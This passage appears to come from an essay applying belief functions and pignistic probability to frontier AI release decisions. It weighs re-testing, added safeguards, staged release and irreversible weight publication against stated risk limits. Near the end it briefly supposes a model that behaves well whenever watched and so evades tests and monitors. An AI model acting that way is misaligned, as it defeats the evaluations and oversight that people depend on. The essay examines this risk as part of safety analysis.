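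BetP can also seem unnecessary. If belief and plausibility are on the same side of the limit, the interval is enough to decide. If they are on opposite sides, the evidence does not settle the question, and BetP's answer comes from the equal split.

### The case for keeping it

A developer has to decide, and any decision resolves the ambiguity in one direction or the other. An executive who looks at an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0101 and approves the release has in effect decided that less than 99% of the ignorance mass belongs to "catastrophe". A go or no-go decision discards more information than BetP does, since it has only two possible outcomes. On this view, the transformation is an explicit method for a step that executives otherwise take by intuition.

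A tie-breaking rule is useful when the evidence doesn't settle whether to release a model. Agreeing on the rule before the results arrive makes it harder to reason towards the answer that someone wants, which is important because developers face commercial pressure to release. But the same argument supports any rule that the developer fixes in advance, including the cautious one, so it is no reason to prefer an equal split.

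The risk limit already accounts for how bad a catastrophe would be, since it is set at 0.01 because the loss is 99 times the gain. A defender of BetP can therefore argue that judging by the worst case as well might count the same danger twice. This is only partly right, because the limit reflects the size of the harm while the plausibility reflects how little the developer knows, and someone can reasonably care about both. A stronger objection to the cautious rule is that it would block almost any new kind of model, because limited evidence always leaves a lot of mass undecided.

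Anthropic's policy combines both approaches. Requiring a "strong argument" for safety is like requiring a high belief in "safe". Under the cautious rule with a limit of 0.01, a developer releases the model only when that belief is above 0.99. The requirement to weigh risks against benefits is closer to an expected utility calculation, which is what BetP is for. A developer who followed the first standard would not use the equal split, because ignorance is not an argument for safety.

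To address the worries about the list and the missing information, the developer can fix the list of outcomes before running the tests, ideally with outside reviewers, and store the masses for each test. It can also report belief and plausibility beside BetP, along with the share of the ignorance mass that would change the verdict. The European code already has a similar requirement that developers describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

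With these precautions, the reduction to a single probability does not defeat the purpose of using belief functions, because they still determine how the evidence combines and anyone can challenge the last step. An executive who reads "0.0051, release unless over 99% of the undecided mass is bad" knows that the list hardly matters. One who reads "0.0102, hold, but release if the share is under 49%" knows that the evidence has not settled the question, even though the rule has produced a verdict, and fixing the list in advance does not change that.

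### Testing again, adding safeguards and releasing in stages

A catastrophe can be irreversible, but a developer who holds a model back can still release it later. Comparing release at 0.49 with holding at 0 wrongly treats holding as final. Suppose the developer has run three independent tests and can run a fourth, also independent, before deciding. A dangerous model has a 0.9 chance of failing the new test and otherwise passes.

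| Plan | Pignistic value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Test again and release only after a pass | +0.94 | +0.89 |
| Hold for good | 0 | 0 |

The values for another test leave out the loss from delay. Under the pignistic rule, waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.45, nearly half the gain from a safe release. The pignistic and cautious rules disagreed about release, but both favour another test if it is quick. A BetP of 0.0051 is therefore a reason to release now only if no such test is available or the loss from delay is very large. If the new test can't detect what the old ones missed, it adds delay and false assurance.

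Delaying a release postpones its useful applications and may let less careful competitors move ahead. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* asks decision-makers, among other things, to describe the downsides of delay. Someone should estimate these before the results come in, for the same reason that the list of outcomes should be fixed by then.

The developer can also make the model safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers' choices change the risk of disaster, so AI development is not a roll of dice with fixed odds. Suppose that, before the further test, the developer adds a safeguard that would stop nine catastrophes in ten. The interval falls from [0.001, 0.101] to [0.0001, 0.0101], and BetP falls to 0.0051. These numbers are the same as after the further test, but the improvement does not depend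 on whether the model recognises tests, as long as the developer has other evidence that the safeguard works. Anthropic made this kind of decision when it paused to improve its misuse classifiers.

Staged release is a further option. The European code lists it among its examples of safety measures, with access for vetted users first and wider access as monitoring allows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for each stage: closed environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse once the public has access. Suppose that a limited release gains 0.3 if the model is safe and loses 2 if it is dangerous, because monitoring catches the problem early. With the masses from before the further test:

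| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Pignistic value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 1 | −99 | −4.1 | −9.1 |
| Release to vetted users | 0.3 | −2 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules choose the limited release. Its lower stakes raise the risk limit to 0.3 ÷ 2.3 = 0.13, which is above the whole interval for catastrophe, so the choice no longer depends on how the ignorance mass is divided.

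This depends on how well the monitoring works. Suppose it has a known chance of missing the danger, and a miss leads to the same loss of 99 as before. The limited release is then worth more than holding only if that chance is below 3.7% under the pignistic rule, or 0.7% under the cautious one. A model that behaves well whenever someone is watching could go undetected by the monitors as well as the tests.

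A staged release also helps only while the developer can reverse it. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people can copy them and nobody can recall them. Plausibility is a better guide than BetP for deciding whether to publish the weights, because the developer could not undo a mistake that later evidence revealed.
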